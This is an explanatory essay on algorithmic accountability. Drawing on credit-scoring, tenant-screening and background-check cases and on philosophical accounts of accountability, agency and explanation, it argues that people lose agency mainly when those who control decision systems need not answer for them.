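# Knowing how an AI system works and holding its controllers to account

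## Who decides, who is affected and what is hidden

Algorithmic accountability means making people and organisations answer for decisions they make with the help of computer systems, including artificial intelligence (AI). Lenders, employers, hospitals and parole boards now use such systems, and most of the people affected do not know how the systems work. Much of the public debate treats that ignorance as the main problem. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, observed that writers on the subject often equate accountability with transparency, as if revealing how an algorithm works were enough. She thinks this view is too narrow and that more attention should go to the people who design and use algorithms, and to those who can hold those people to account.

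### A phone contract in Austria

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a specialist in such assessments, according to which she was not creditworthy enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described what happened next in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It lost in October 2019 but still told her nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered that CK had received enough information.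 CK then went to court herself, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, even though the profile behind the refusal put her below the level needed for payments of €10 a month.

The *mechanism* here is the internal workings of the scoring system. In general, the word covers a system's code, its features (the facts about a person that go in), its weights (the numbers that set how much each fact counts) and its training data (the past cases from which developers derive the weights). An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK would need to see, including the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, the mathematical formula, and the value she had received on each factor.

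The *decision process* is wider and includes everything that leads to the decision: the system, the people and rules around it, and the incentives of those who run it. The phone operator chose to ask for a credit score before selling a €10 contract, and it must have had some way of turning the score into a yes or a no, but neither is part of Dun & Bradstreet's formula.

This outer part can matter a great deal. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes how the American insurer UnitedHealth, through a subsidiary, used a tool named nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care while they recovered. Journalists at the news site STAT found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. Someone reading the model's code would have found the forecast but not the target, which was in the managers' instructions.

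A *controlling actor* is a person or body that chooses what a system is for, how to build it or where to use it. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet is the *developer* and the phone operator is the *deployer*. There is no *commissioning authority*, a public body that orders or buys a system for its own work. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) studies a municipality that fits this role, as it considers an AI recruitment tool before using it. A commissioning authority is usually the deployer as well. The roles also overlap because customers adapt systems after delivery and some organisations both develop and use them. The EU's AI Act still gives developers (which it calls providers) and deployers separate duties, although its requirements for listed high-risk uses start only on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*.

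The operator refused CK a contract, but it relied on another company's score. The CJEU had already ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, as Richard de la Tour (2024), the court's adviser in CK's case, recalled in his opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A scoring company can therefore be a decision-maker in law even if it never deals with the customer.

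The customer therefore has to show how heavily the other company relied on the score, which she is badly placed to do. Germany's Federal Court of Justice lightened this burden on 21 October 2026. According to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, a German article on the ruling, she now has to show only that the other company received a score and refused her soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the company relied heavily on the score, and the scoring company may try to rebut this.

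CK is the *decision subject*, the person about whom the system decides or helps to decide. A *forum* is a body to which a controlling actor must give an account. The forums in CK's case were the data protection authority and the courts. In other cases, the forum may be a regulator, a parliament or an electorate.

### Where the ignorance comes from

CK did not know how her score came about. People can be in that position for quite different reasons, and Cofone separates three.

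Technical complexity is the obstacle to knowing how an AI system works that gets the most attention. A deep learning model picks up patterns across thousands of data points, and often even its engineers cannot say exactly why a particular input led to a particular output. They can still say what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs. A second obstacle is lack of expertise. A trained statistician could follow the system, but the person it scores and her lawyer cannot, so an expert interpreter helps. The third is deliberate secrecy, where somebody who has the information withholds it, citing trade secrets, security or the danger that people will game the system. An interpreter cannot help with that, so somebody with authority has to ask whether the reason is good.

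CK's ignorance seems to result mostly from deliberate secrecy. The court's expert could describe the scoring as a formula that yields a rating once the right numbers go in, which suggests that its makers understood it. The company never gave CK the formula. If it had, her lack of expertise would have been the next obstacle, and the CJEU held that a complex formula on its own would not be an adequate explanation.

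Credit scoring can be more open than this. Until March 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculated its scores from about 250 data attributes. It then moved to 12 defined criteria and a points system that lets consumers recalculate their own score, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*.

In practice the reasons are mixed, and a company may blame complexity when it has simply chosen not to disclose something. One way to tell the difference is to look at what the company was asked. Complexity may well explain why nobody can account for a single patient's forecast, but not why an insurer will not say how many patients it refused.

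### What there is to know about a system

Even a skilled person with full access can find a system opaque. Creel examines this kind of opacity in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), and expressly sets aside opacity caused by concealment or a lack of training. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge such a person might have, which she calls functional, structural and run transparency.

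*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning the high-level rules the system uses to turn an input into an output. In CK's case, this would be knowledge of the rule that turns a date of birth, an address and a sex into a credit score. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a little of this knowledge when it told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

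*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, and can make mistakes in doing so. In Creel's example, cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. For CK, structural transparency would mean knowing whether the company's program actually weights those data equally.

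*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data actually used. When balloons carry telescopes to high altitude, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the measurements, and nobody could find that fault by reading the program. The risk scores that some American courts use to predict reoffending are an example closer to CK's case. These scores often draw on the number of earlier arrests. Where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the bias comes in with the data, and studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal it. CK's most pressing question is also about a particular run, namely what went into the profile that the operator relied on and why it differed so much from the score that the company disclosed to her.

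Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. With a small neural network, for instance, one can trace how every unit responds to a given picture and still not know what rule the network has learned for sorting pictures. For CK the gap runs the other way. A perfectly truthful statement of the scoring rule would not tell her whether the company had applied that rule to her. The court's expert saw the difficulty. Besides the formula, the expert wanted the company to produce at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period, so that somebody could check the stated rule against real results. (Those profiles contain other people's personal data, which raised a fresh legal problem.)

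Even if CK had all three kinds of transparency and knew exactly how Dun & Bradstreet arrived at her score, she would not know why the operator wanted a good credit rating for a €10 contract, whether anyone there could overrule the score, or who had to put things right if it was wrong. Brännström and colleagues make the same point about a rejected job applicant, whose question is about a process that includes other candidates, acceptance criteria and people who decide. The algorithm is only one part of that process.

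### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In political talk the word can mean almost any good quality in an institution, and Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough to check whether a given official or agency is accountable at all.

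Bovens's definition of accountability requires the actor to be under a formal or informal obligation, so a company that publishes whatever it likes whenever it likes does not qualify. The actor must address a specific forum, and the forum must be able to question what it hears. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. Consequences need only be possible, and that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

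CK's case has all of these parts. Dun & Bradstreet was the actor, EU data protection law supplied the obligation, and the courts asked questions and reached a final, enforceable judgment. By Bovens's test an accountability relation existed, but it worked badly because the body in charge of enforcement did not pursue the matter. Bovens separates the question of whether accountability exists from the question of whether it works well, which is useful when a company points to a complaints procedure as proof that nothing is wrong.

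The phone operator was not a party to the case before the CJEU. When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Johnson, who applies his definition to algorithms, uses a bridge collapse as a comparison. Investigators ask whether the failed beam was flawed, the designers specified the wrong size, the builders fitted it badly or somebody allowed too much weight on the bridge. Each question concerns a different actor and a different standard. She expects accountability for algorithms to work like this once it is established, but thinks the standards for designing and using algorithms are still largely missing.

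Johnson also insists that the algorithm itself cannot be the actor, because it has no obligations, cannot respond to questioning and cannot face consequences. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports a contrasting view from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting a scoring model may help the next customer, but it doesn't make anyone justify having built it or relied on it, and that justification is central to accountability as Bovens defines it.

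It also matters whom the actor answers to. Lechterman cites a finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A scoring company could be in the same position. Dun & Bradstreet profiled CK for the phone operator, and it might answer to the operator for every error without having to answer to CK at all. Accountability also depends on standards that must be set separately. A forum can check whether a company followed the rules on using a customer's sex in a credit score, but somebody has to set those rules first.

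Every element of Bovens's definition concerns what the actor did, how it justifies that, or what consequences it may face. The system's mechanism matters as evidence of that conduct. A court may have to examine the formula to decide whether a company used someone's data lawfully, which is why Bovens counts open information among the important prerequisites of accountability. He denies that it is sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) likewise questions whether being able to see inside a system means being able to govern it. A German consumer who recalculates her SCHUFA score knows the mechanism rather well, but that knowledge does not oblige anyone to hear her complaint if a landlord then turns her away.

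A forum can also judge some conduct without knowing how the system works. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers who had low ratings or whom its system had flagged for suspected fraud, as the law firm Mills & Reeve reports in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. The authority objected to leaving such serious decisions to automated processing alone, and that objection would apply however the fraud detector worked.

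The definition therefore leaves open how much of the mechanism a forum or a decision subject needs to know. The answer under the thesis examined here is that a person loses agency when those who control an AI system do not have to answer for what it does, and that not knowing how the system works is not enough by itself to cause this loss. Agency here means the capacity to act effectively on one's own values and to understand one's situation well enough to do so.

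## Why not knowing how a system works differs from losing agency

The argument for this thesis has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People rely all their lives on things whose workings they cannot explain, and they remain agents.
2. To be an agent, a person must be able to act effectively on her values and to interpret her own situation.
3. For both purposes she mostly needs to know about the decision and the people responsible for it, and seldom about the mechanism.
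4. A person at the mercy of somebody else's unchecked power is not free, however well she understands how that power works.
5. Not knowing the mechanism is therefore no loss of agency in itself, whereas having no way to make the controlling actor answer is.

Most of the disagreement among philosophers concerns the claim that people seldom need to know the mechanism.

### Relying on what one cannot explain

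The American philosopher John Hardwig defended the first premise in a 1985 article, *Epistemic Dependence*. He pointed out that he believed many things without having evidence for them himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He had not done the studies and lacked the training to judge them, but he had good reason to think that other people had good evidence, and he argued that this can make a belief rational. A layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would often end up with worse beliefs than one who deferred to experts. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, probably none of whom could have done or checked every part of the work.

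This applies to action as well as belief. A patient can take a medicine without knowing what it does to her cells, and a passenger can fly to a wedding without being able to explain lift. Both are pursuing their own goals, and both would get less done if they had to learn the chemistry or aerodynamics first. Hardly anyone in a modern society would have agency if it required this kind of knowledge.

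But people have reasons to trust medicines and aircraft. A patient agrees to the treatment and can stop it, a regulator has looked at the trials, and the manufacturer may have to pay if the drug harms her. Pilots share their passengers' risk. CK, by contrast, never chose the scoring company, which worked for the phone operator, and the score it showed her did not fit the refusal. Hardwig's argument applies to people who have good reason to trust the experts they rely on, and CK had reason not to trust the company. So the first premise is true, but it does not explain what could give a person reason to trust a system she cannot check.

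### What agency requires

In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish two kinds of agency. *Practical agency* is the ability to act effectively according to one's values. A woman who wants a successful career needs to know how her profession and employer work, so a supervisor who withholds that information interferes with her practical agency. *Cognitive agency* is the ability to understand important parts of one's life and to decide what to believe and feel about them. Lacking information can impair it even when the information would not change what the person does. A lie told to spare someone's feelings still leaves her with a false picture of her situation, and withholding important facts can do the same.

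Each kind of agency supports a claim to information, though other considerations can outweigh it. Practical agency gives a person a claim to information about a decision system if the system has restricted what she can do, the effects on her life are serious, and the information would help her correct or reduce them. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purportedly judges her on things she is responsible for, such as a criminal record. For cognitive agency, high stakes are enough to support a claim, but she needs less detail. She may only need to know that an automated system was involved, what its important limits are, and which factors mattered most.

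Rubel and colleagues anticipate the objection that providing such information costs money and most people would never use it. They reply that doctors must tell patients about the risks of treatment, even though few refuse it after hearing about them. The cost to the organisation can weaken the claim to such information in a particular case.

A person may need to know only roughly how a system works to act on its mistakes, as the case of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas suggests. The Red Cross turned her down for a job after the background-check company ChoicePoint reported a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. The charge belonged to another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint had an address and a Social Security number that would have distinguished the two women, but its "instant" product did not use them. Taylor did not need to see the code. Once she knew that quick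 searches confused her with other people, she could insist on a more careful search or supply a better report of her own.

But knowing about the errors did not ensure that Taylor could correct them. She found at least ten other companies with false reports about her, and one of them, PublicData.com, had an explicit policy of not changing its records when people pointed out mistakes. Rubel and colleagues therefore argue that people have a claim to correct false information about themselves, as well as to learn of it.

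They also accept that the information may go to someone who acts for the person. One example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to prison after consulting a secret risk score. They think that information for use in his case should go mostly to his lawyers, and they see no reason to believe that details of how the software works would advance his cognitive agency.

### The Arroyo case

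Another of their cases concerns Carmen Arroyo, a tenant in Connecticut. They wrote about it before the trial, which changed the understanding of the case. The judge set out the facts in the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023).

An accident in July 2015 left Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to walk, talk or look after himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home, and Arroyo asked to move from her one-bedroom flat to a larger one in the same building so that he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked his background with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's screening product. The report came back with the words "Record(s) Found". The on-site manager told Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

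Rubel and colleagues believed that CoreLogic had told the landlord no more than this either, but CrimSAFE shows each new user the full record by default. WinnResidential had turned that setting off for on-site staff because its executives feared that employees who earned commission on lettings would decide in their own interest. The executives could still look up the record. When Arroyo complained to the state's human rights commission, the company answered that it did not know the facts behind the criminal background findings and trusted the results. The judge found this answer inconsistent with testimony from the regional manager who had signed it. The family did not know what was in the record because the landlord had chosen to hide it from on-site staff and nobody who could see it told them.

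CrimSAFE is fairly easy to understand. CoreLogic has a database of over half a billion criminal records and sorts them into 36 types of offence. For each type, the landlord enters how many years back a record should count, with separate limits for convictions and for charges without a conviction. The software finds records that match the applicant and drops those outside the landlord's limits. The matching process is proprietary, but knowing it would not have helped Arroyo, because the match was correct. Mikhail had a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from an arrest the year before his accident.

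She would have gained much more from knowing about the charge and knowing that the landlord counted charges that had not led to a conviction. Three weeks before WinnResidential rejected Mikhail, the US housing department published guidance that a landlord cannot justify a policy of excluding people merely because of an arrest. Anyone could have objected to the landlord's policy on that ground without knowing how the software matched records to people.

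Arroyo learned about the charge by late December 2016, after the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a local non-profit, took up her case. She sent Mikhail's medical history to the court in Pennsylvania, and in April 2017 the court confirmed by letter that the charge had been withdrawn. Knowing about the charge had let her act on it, but this did not get Mikhail the flat. WinnResidential accepted him on 23 June 2017, ten days after the commission held a hearing on her complaint, and in August it agreed to pay $50,000 and train its staff. The judge saw no evidence of why the company had changed its mind, though she thought one might infer that the complaint was at least part of the reason. The complaint asked the landlord to make an allowance for Mikhail's disability, so Arroyo could perhaps have brought it without learning which record had counted against him.

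Arroyo and the Center also sued CoreLogic. They argued that screening by criminal record disproportionately excludes Black and Hispanic applicants, and that CoreLogic was liable for this along with its customers. The trial judge disagreed, but awarded $4,000 because CoreLogic had refused for four and a half months in 2016 to release Mikhail's file unless his mother produced a power of attorney, which he was legally unable to give.

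In February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, overturned even that award in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The judges held that Arroyo had never sent valid proof that she was her son's legal conservator, even after CoreLogic told her what it needed. They also agreed that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, since the landlord chose which records counted, how far back to look, who could see the results and whether to accept the tenant. The Center had no standing to sue, because an organisation cannot create its own injury by spending money to oppose what somebody else does.

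But CoreLogic had advertised CrimSAFE as a tool that relieves staff of "the burden of interpreting criminal search results". Under the ruling, a company can sell a tool by promising that customers won't need to exercise judgement, then avoid liability because the customer was supposed to exercise it.

Still, the order of events supports the third premise. The Arroyos got the flat in June 2017, when they knew far less about CrimSAFE than they later would. By 2023, a ten-day trial had revealed more about it than any applicant would ask to know, but in the end they got nothing from CoreLogic. This is only one case, and they had expert help, but their problem was clearly not the lack of a full account of how CrimSAFE worked.

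### Power that nobody checks

The fourth premise comes from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who set out an account of freedom as *non-domination* in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit thinks a slave with a kindly master is unfree even when the master leaves her alone, because he could interfere whenever he liked and nobody could stop him. He objects to a more familiar view, that a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her, because it would count the slave as free at those times. Interference does not dominate people if they can control it, as citizens might control a fair tax law.

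Knowledge does little to change the slave's position. If she has studied her master for years and can predict his every mood, she will avoid some beatings but remain his slave.

This does not by itself establish the conclusion, because Pettit's subject is freedom and the conclusion is about agency. A slave with a lenient master may get a good deal done. Pettit points out that people in her position learn to flatter their masters and censor themselves, so their masters' wishes shape what they do as well as their own. But that won't be enough to show a loss of agency to someone who measures agency only by what a person manages to do. For them, the conclusion should be the weaker one that unchecked power puts agency at risk, and removes it when the person who holds that power uses it badly.

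If knowledge and the ability to challenge a decision are separate, a person should be able to have either without the other. The table below gives an example of each combination. The first comes from Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation*. The Australian government estimated benefit claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly earnings evenly over the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Campaigners publicised the method, and claimants could then correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own file.

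| Knows the mechanism? | Can challenge the decision? | Example | What becomes of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, in outline | Yes | An Australian claimant who knows the averaging method and disputes her debt | She understands the error and can do something about it |
| Yes, in outline | No | Catherine Taylor, facing a company that will not amend its records | She understands what is happening and cannot stop it |
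| No | Yes | Carmen Arroyo before the state commission in 2017 | Her son gets the flat, although she does not know how the software matches records |
| No | No | Carmen Arroyo in the summer of 2016, before she had help | She can neither make sense of the refusal nor do much about it |

In 2017, Taylor knew more about the kind of system that had harmed her, but Arroyo was better able to live as she wanted, which is what the thesis predicts.

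Knowledge and challenge are less independent than they appear in the table. Arroyo could complain only because she knew that a check had taken place, that it had gone against her son, and which company had turned him down. Many people never learn enough to complain. According to Rubel and colleagues, American law lets a background-check company report on people without telling them, provided it keeps strict procedures to ensure that its information is complete and up to date.

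### Whether people have a right to an explanation

How much a person must know before she can challenge a decision is one of the main questions in a debate about whether there is a moral right to an explanation. (Legal rights of this kind are a separate matter.)

Vredenburgh thinks that there is a right to explanation. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important interest that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest she has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, which covers being able to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, plan one's conduct to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., who is executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without learning the charge or the procedure, can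 do none of these things. The interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid.

She argues that, to speak up for themselves, people need an explanation in terms of rules. To plan, they need to know the rule and what generally leads people to satisfy it. To object or have a say, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it.

She does not think that a piece of evidence alone is usually an adequate substitute. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that used personality tests and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal employment commission that the tests were discriminatory. Most applicants do not have that kind of help, and without knowing the employer's reason for using a test, they will struggle to see what might be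 wrong with it.

Vredenburgh also considers how detailed explanations should be. A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to help, a detailed one is beyond most people, and tailoring explanations to each person would burden decision-makers too heavily. She proposes requiring disclosure of only the high-level rule, which Creel calls functional transparency, and giving people free access to experts who can help them use it, much as caseworkers do in a welfare office.

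So even this defence of a right to explanation requires disclosing only part of the mechanism, not the code or a trace of how the program handled one person's data. The third premise must be qualified to that extent. A court or regulator can overturn a bad decision afterwards, but it cannot restore the years in which someone would have prepared differently if she had known the rule.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that such a right exists in most cases. They consider a right to explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions, a right to explanations of whole automated systems, and a right based on public reason, the idea that those who exercise public power owe citizens reasons they can accept. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They also see no good reason to demand more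 justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies elsewhere. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

The Arroyo case partly supports them. If a senior manager at WinnResidential had opened the record and thought about it, Mikhail might have moved in without his mother receiving any explanation. But the complaint about singling out automated decisions does not apply to Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any opaque bureaucracy. The appeal to rarity is not decisive either, because a person who receives an unexplained refusal cannot tell whether hers is one of the rare cases. Criminal procedure protects every defendant partly for the sake of the minority whom courts would otherwise wrongly convict, and a right to explanation might work the same way.

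Cordasco and Véliz raised a different objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026. An explanation that helps someone to stand up for herself has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that an independent person can check it. They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy when the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance. For example, an editor choosing first novels could promise to accept whichever manuscript scored highest on a published list of features. Anyone could then check her decisions, but she would probably publish worse books.

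Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. A general duty to give full explanations would make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy alone cannot justify that duty. When organisations do owe a full explanation, they owe it for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

This is a real difficulty for systems that find their own patterns in data. Vredenburgh would let an institution decide with a complex model and explain the decision with a simpler rule, but that rule may not be the decision's true basis. She accepts more abstract explanations when the stakes are high and an institution is handing out benefits. When it imposes harms or deals with entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. The trade-off hardly arises for the Arroyos or the Australian claimants, because a landlord's table of years and a formula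 for averaging income are both rules that somebody wrote in advance.

Two other papers distinguish explaining a decision from explaining how a machine works. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more than transparency for fairness, planning and the chance to contest decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that people can explain even high-risk decisions made with the support of an opaque system, as long as the system does not largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check its output.

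WinnResidential's on-site manager could not check CrimSAFE's output. The report she received included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant, but she had no access to the records.

### Understanding as part of freedom

In the arguments so far, explanation matters mainly for what people can do with it. Vredenburgh, in *Freedom at Work* (2022), argues that explanation is also valuable in itself, and this argument is the hardest challenge to the thesis.

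Vredenburgh imagines an unjust society with a truthful, all-knowing oracle. The oracle announces that the society will become just within five years, and it does. A centralised algorithmic system now shares out benefits and burdens and administers the laws, and it is so complex that only the oracle understands it. People know that their society is just but not why. She expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong, even though by assumption there is no injustice left for an explanation to uncover.

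Her account of that feeling draws on Hegel. People cannot help taking some attitude to the institutions they live under, from identifying with them to opposing them, and she calls this attitude a *practical orientation*. It should fit what the institutions are really like, and people should hold it for reasons they can grasp. A pupil who understands why compulsory schooling is good can live those years more freely. The same kind of understanding helps teachers and police officers carry out duties that no rulebook spells out completely. People who have no way of gaining this understanding are alienated, even if the institution deserves their support. An oracle's assurance that it does would not be enough, because understanding the reasons is part of having the right orientation.

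If she is right, people may lose some of their cognitive agency even when every decision about them is fair. But readers of the example may also be reacting to a lack of accountability. Nobody in the oracle's society can explain or justify what the system does, so by Bovens's definition nobody can properly give an account of it. To test this, suppose that a small group of officials understands the system, answers to a court for it and wins every case, while the citizens never hear the reasons. Much of the unease goes away, but probably not all of it. The citizens now rely on trust, as Hardwig did with research on smoking, but they have to trust that the people who arrange their lives do so fairly, which is different from trusting a fact about tobacco.

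The thesis has to concede this, but the concession is more about institutions than about how AI systems work. Vredenburgh wants explanations of how an institution is structured, what role it plays and what makes it good or bad. She thinks that in workplaces, the ways AI isolates and controls workers threaten such explanations more than technical opacity does. She requires only that the explanations be available, not that institutions make sure everyone understands them, because people have other things to do with their lives.

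### When ignorance of the mechanism is harmless

Where a decision matters a good deal to someone, these arguments suggest that she can stay ignorant of most of the mechanism without losing agency if six conditions hold:

1. She knows that a system helped to make the decision, and who is responsible for it.
2. She can find out which facts about her counted, and can correct them if they are wrong. Arroyo waited eight months to learn of one shoplifting charge.
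3. She knows the rule in outline, early enough to plan around it. This matters most where the decision could harm her or deny her something she is entitled to.
4. She can take the decision to a body with the power to change it, soon enough and cheaply enough for the change to be worth having, and with expert help if she needs it.
5. Somebody independent of the controlling actor can test the system for errors that she could never spot herself. Without this she lacks the kind of reason for trust that a patient has when she takes a medicine.
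6. She can learn what the whole arrangement is for and why its makers think it fair.

Trivial decisions call for much less. Rubel and colleagues note that a music recommendation or a suggested driving route does not restrict anyone's practical agency. For decisions about a loan, a job or a home, the third condition requires the controlling actor to reveal part of the mechanism, so the actor needs a good reason to keep even the outline of its rule secret.

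## When a controlling actor may keep the mechanism secret

Controlling actors who refuse to disclose how a system works usually say that people would use the information to cheat, or that competitors would copy the system. New York City, for example, uses priority rules and random numbers to match children to schools, but does not show parents how the process works. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, report that school officials justify this by citing trade secrecy and the danger that parents would game the system.

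Either reason can be a good one, but an organisation with something to hide would give the same reasons.

### What gaming requires

Almost every decision system relies on stand-ins. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, cannot observe this in advance, and so looks at her income, debts and payment history. Cofone and Strandburg call such a stand-in a *proxy*. They define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are, and they argue that disclosure cannot seriously increase it unless four things are true:

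1. The proxy is loose enough for people to satisfy it without having the quality it stands for.
2. The disclosed information concerns facts about themselves that people can change.
3. Changing those facts costs people less than a favourable decision is worth to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

People can't change their age or criminal record to suit a model, and only the designer can choose the model's training data. People can improve their payment history, but Cofone points out that this also makes them better credit risks, so the lender loses nothing.

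Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone without that devotion would do so much unpaid work to get the job. A rule that required only ten hours in total would be easy to game, and it would also be a poor test of devotion, since people volunteer briefly for all sorts of reasons. Accurate rules are usually hard to game because whatever makes them accurate is hard to fake. But an accurate rule can be easy to game if it relies on an accidental link. If a gang always meets in one building, entering it is good evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

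People can also use information about a system in ways that make its decisions better. A woman who learns that a hiring tool wrongly marks down signs of her sex can remove them from her CV. Another applicant may take a course in software the job requires. A controlling actor who counts such behaviour as gaming will overstate the harm of disclosure.

### Whether secrecy makes a model more accurate

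Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. In the standard model, a firm publishes a rule designed with the expectation that people will change their data if approval is worth the effort. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the firm still expects these changes but keeps the rule secret. Applicants then have to guess the rule from cases they know about, such as their friends' loan decisions. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the firm's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is public. If the price is positive, secrecy makes the firm's decisions less accurate.

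Secrecy can hurt the firm badly even when applicants guess nearly right. Applicants change their data only as much as they think necessary, so many of them end up just past the point where they believe approval begins. If the real threshold is slightly higher, the firm refuses them all. Other applicants overestimate what they need and don't try. The firm sets a high bar because it expects good applicants to make the effort to clear it, so it loses many people it wanted.

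A short calculation shows when secrecy must do harm. Let *E* be the share of applicants whose outcome changes because the rule is secret, and let *e* be the error rate of the public rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in *E* would be approved under the public rule and refused under the secret one. Some of these people are creditworthy, so refusing them adds an error. The rest are not, so refusing them removes an error that the public rule would have made. The removed errors cannot exceed *e*, which gives:

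price of opacity = added errors − removed errors = *E* − 2 × removed errors ≥ *E* − 2*e*

Secrecy is therefore certain to make the decisions worse whenever *E* is more than twice *e*. For example, if the public rule gets 5% of cases wrong, this is certain once secrecy changes the outcome for more than 10% of applicants.

The researchers then ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online platform for loans between individuals. Secrecy lowered the firm's accuracy by about nine percentage points when simulated applicants could see only a few earlier decisions, and by about four points when they could see 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have succeeded under a public rule failed under the secret one. The data also included social ties between users, so the researchers could simulate what particular users would learn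 from their contacts. One user would have got a loan on her true data, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She inferred the wrong rule from those refusals, changed her data and lost the loan.

No real borrower changed anything in this experiment, and the researchers counted borrowers as creditworthy if Prosper had given them a good grade, whether or not they repaid. The result also depends on the firm wrongly assuming that applicants will respond as if they knew its rule. A firm that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could allow for them. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed an artificial population for which secrecy improved accuracy. Their work shows that secrecy can backfire, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

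*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about firms from different assumptions. In its model of hiring, some features of an applicant, such as training, make her better at the job, while others only correlate with ability. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the study, *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), gives the example of glasses. If able applicants wear glasses more often, a secret algorithm can use glasses to pick them out. Once the firm publishes the algorithm, everyone wears glasses, so they no longer indicate ability. Able applicants then have to get more training to stand out, which the employer wants.

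Under a broad set of conditions, the firm gains from publishing its algorithm, and sometimes the algorithm also predicts better. Applicants may be worse off, because the able ones could get by with less training when the algorithm was secret. The model leaves out competition between firms, so it has no bearing on trade secrets. It also assumes that applicants have something useful to invest in, which is not true of people who file false insurance claims.

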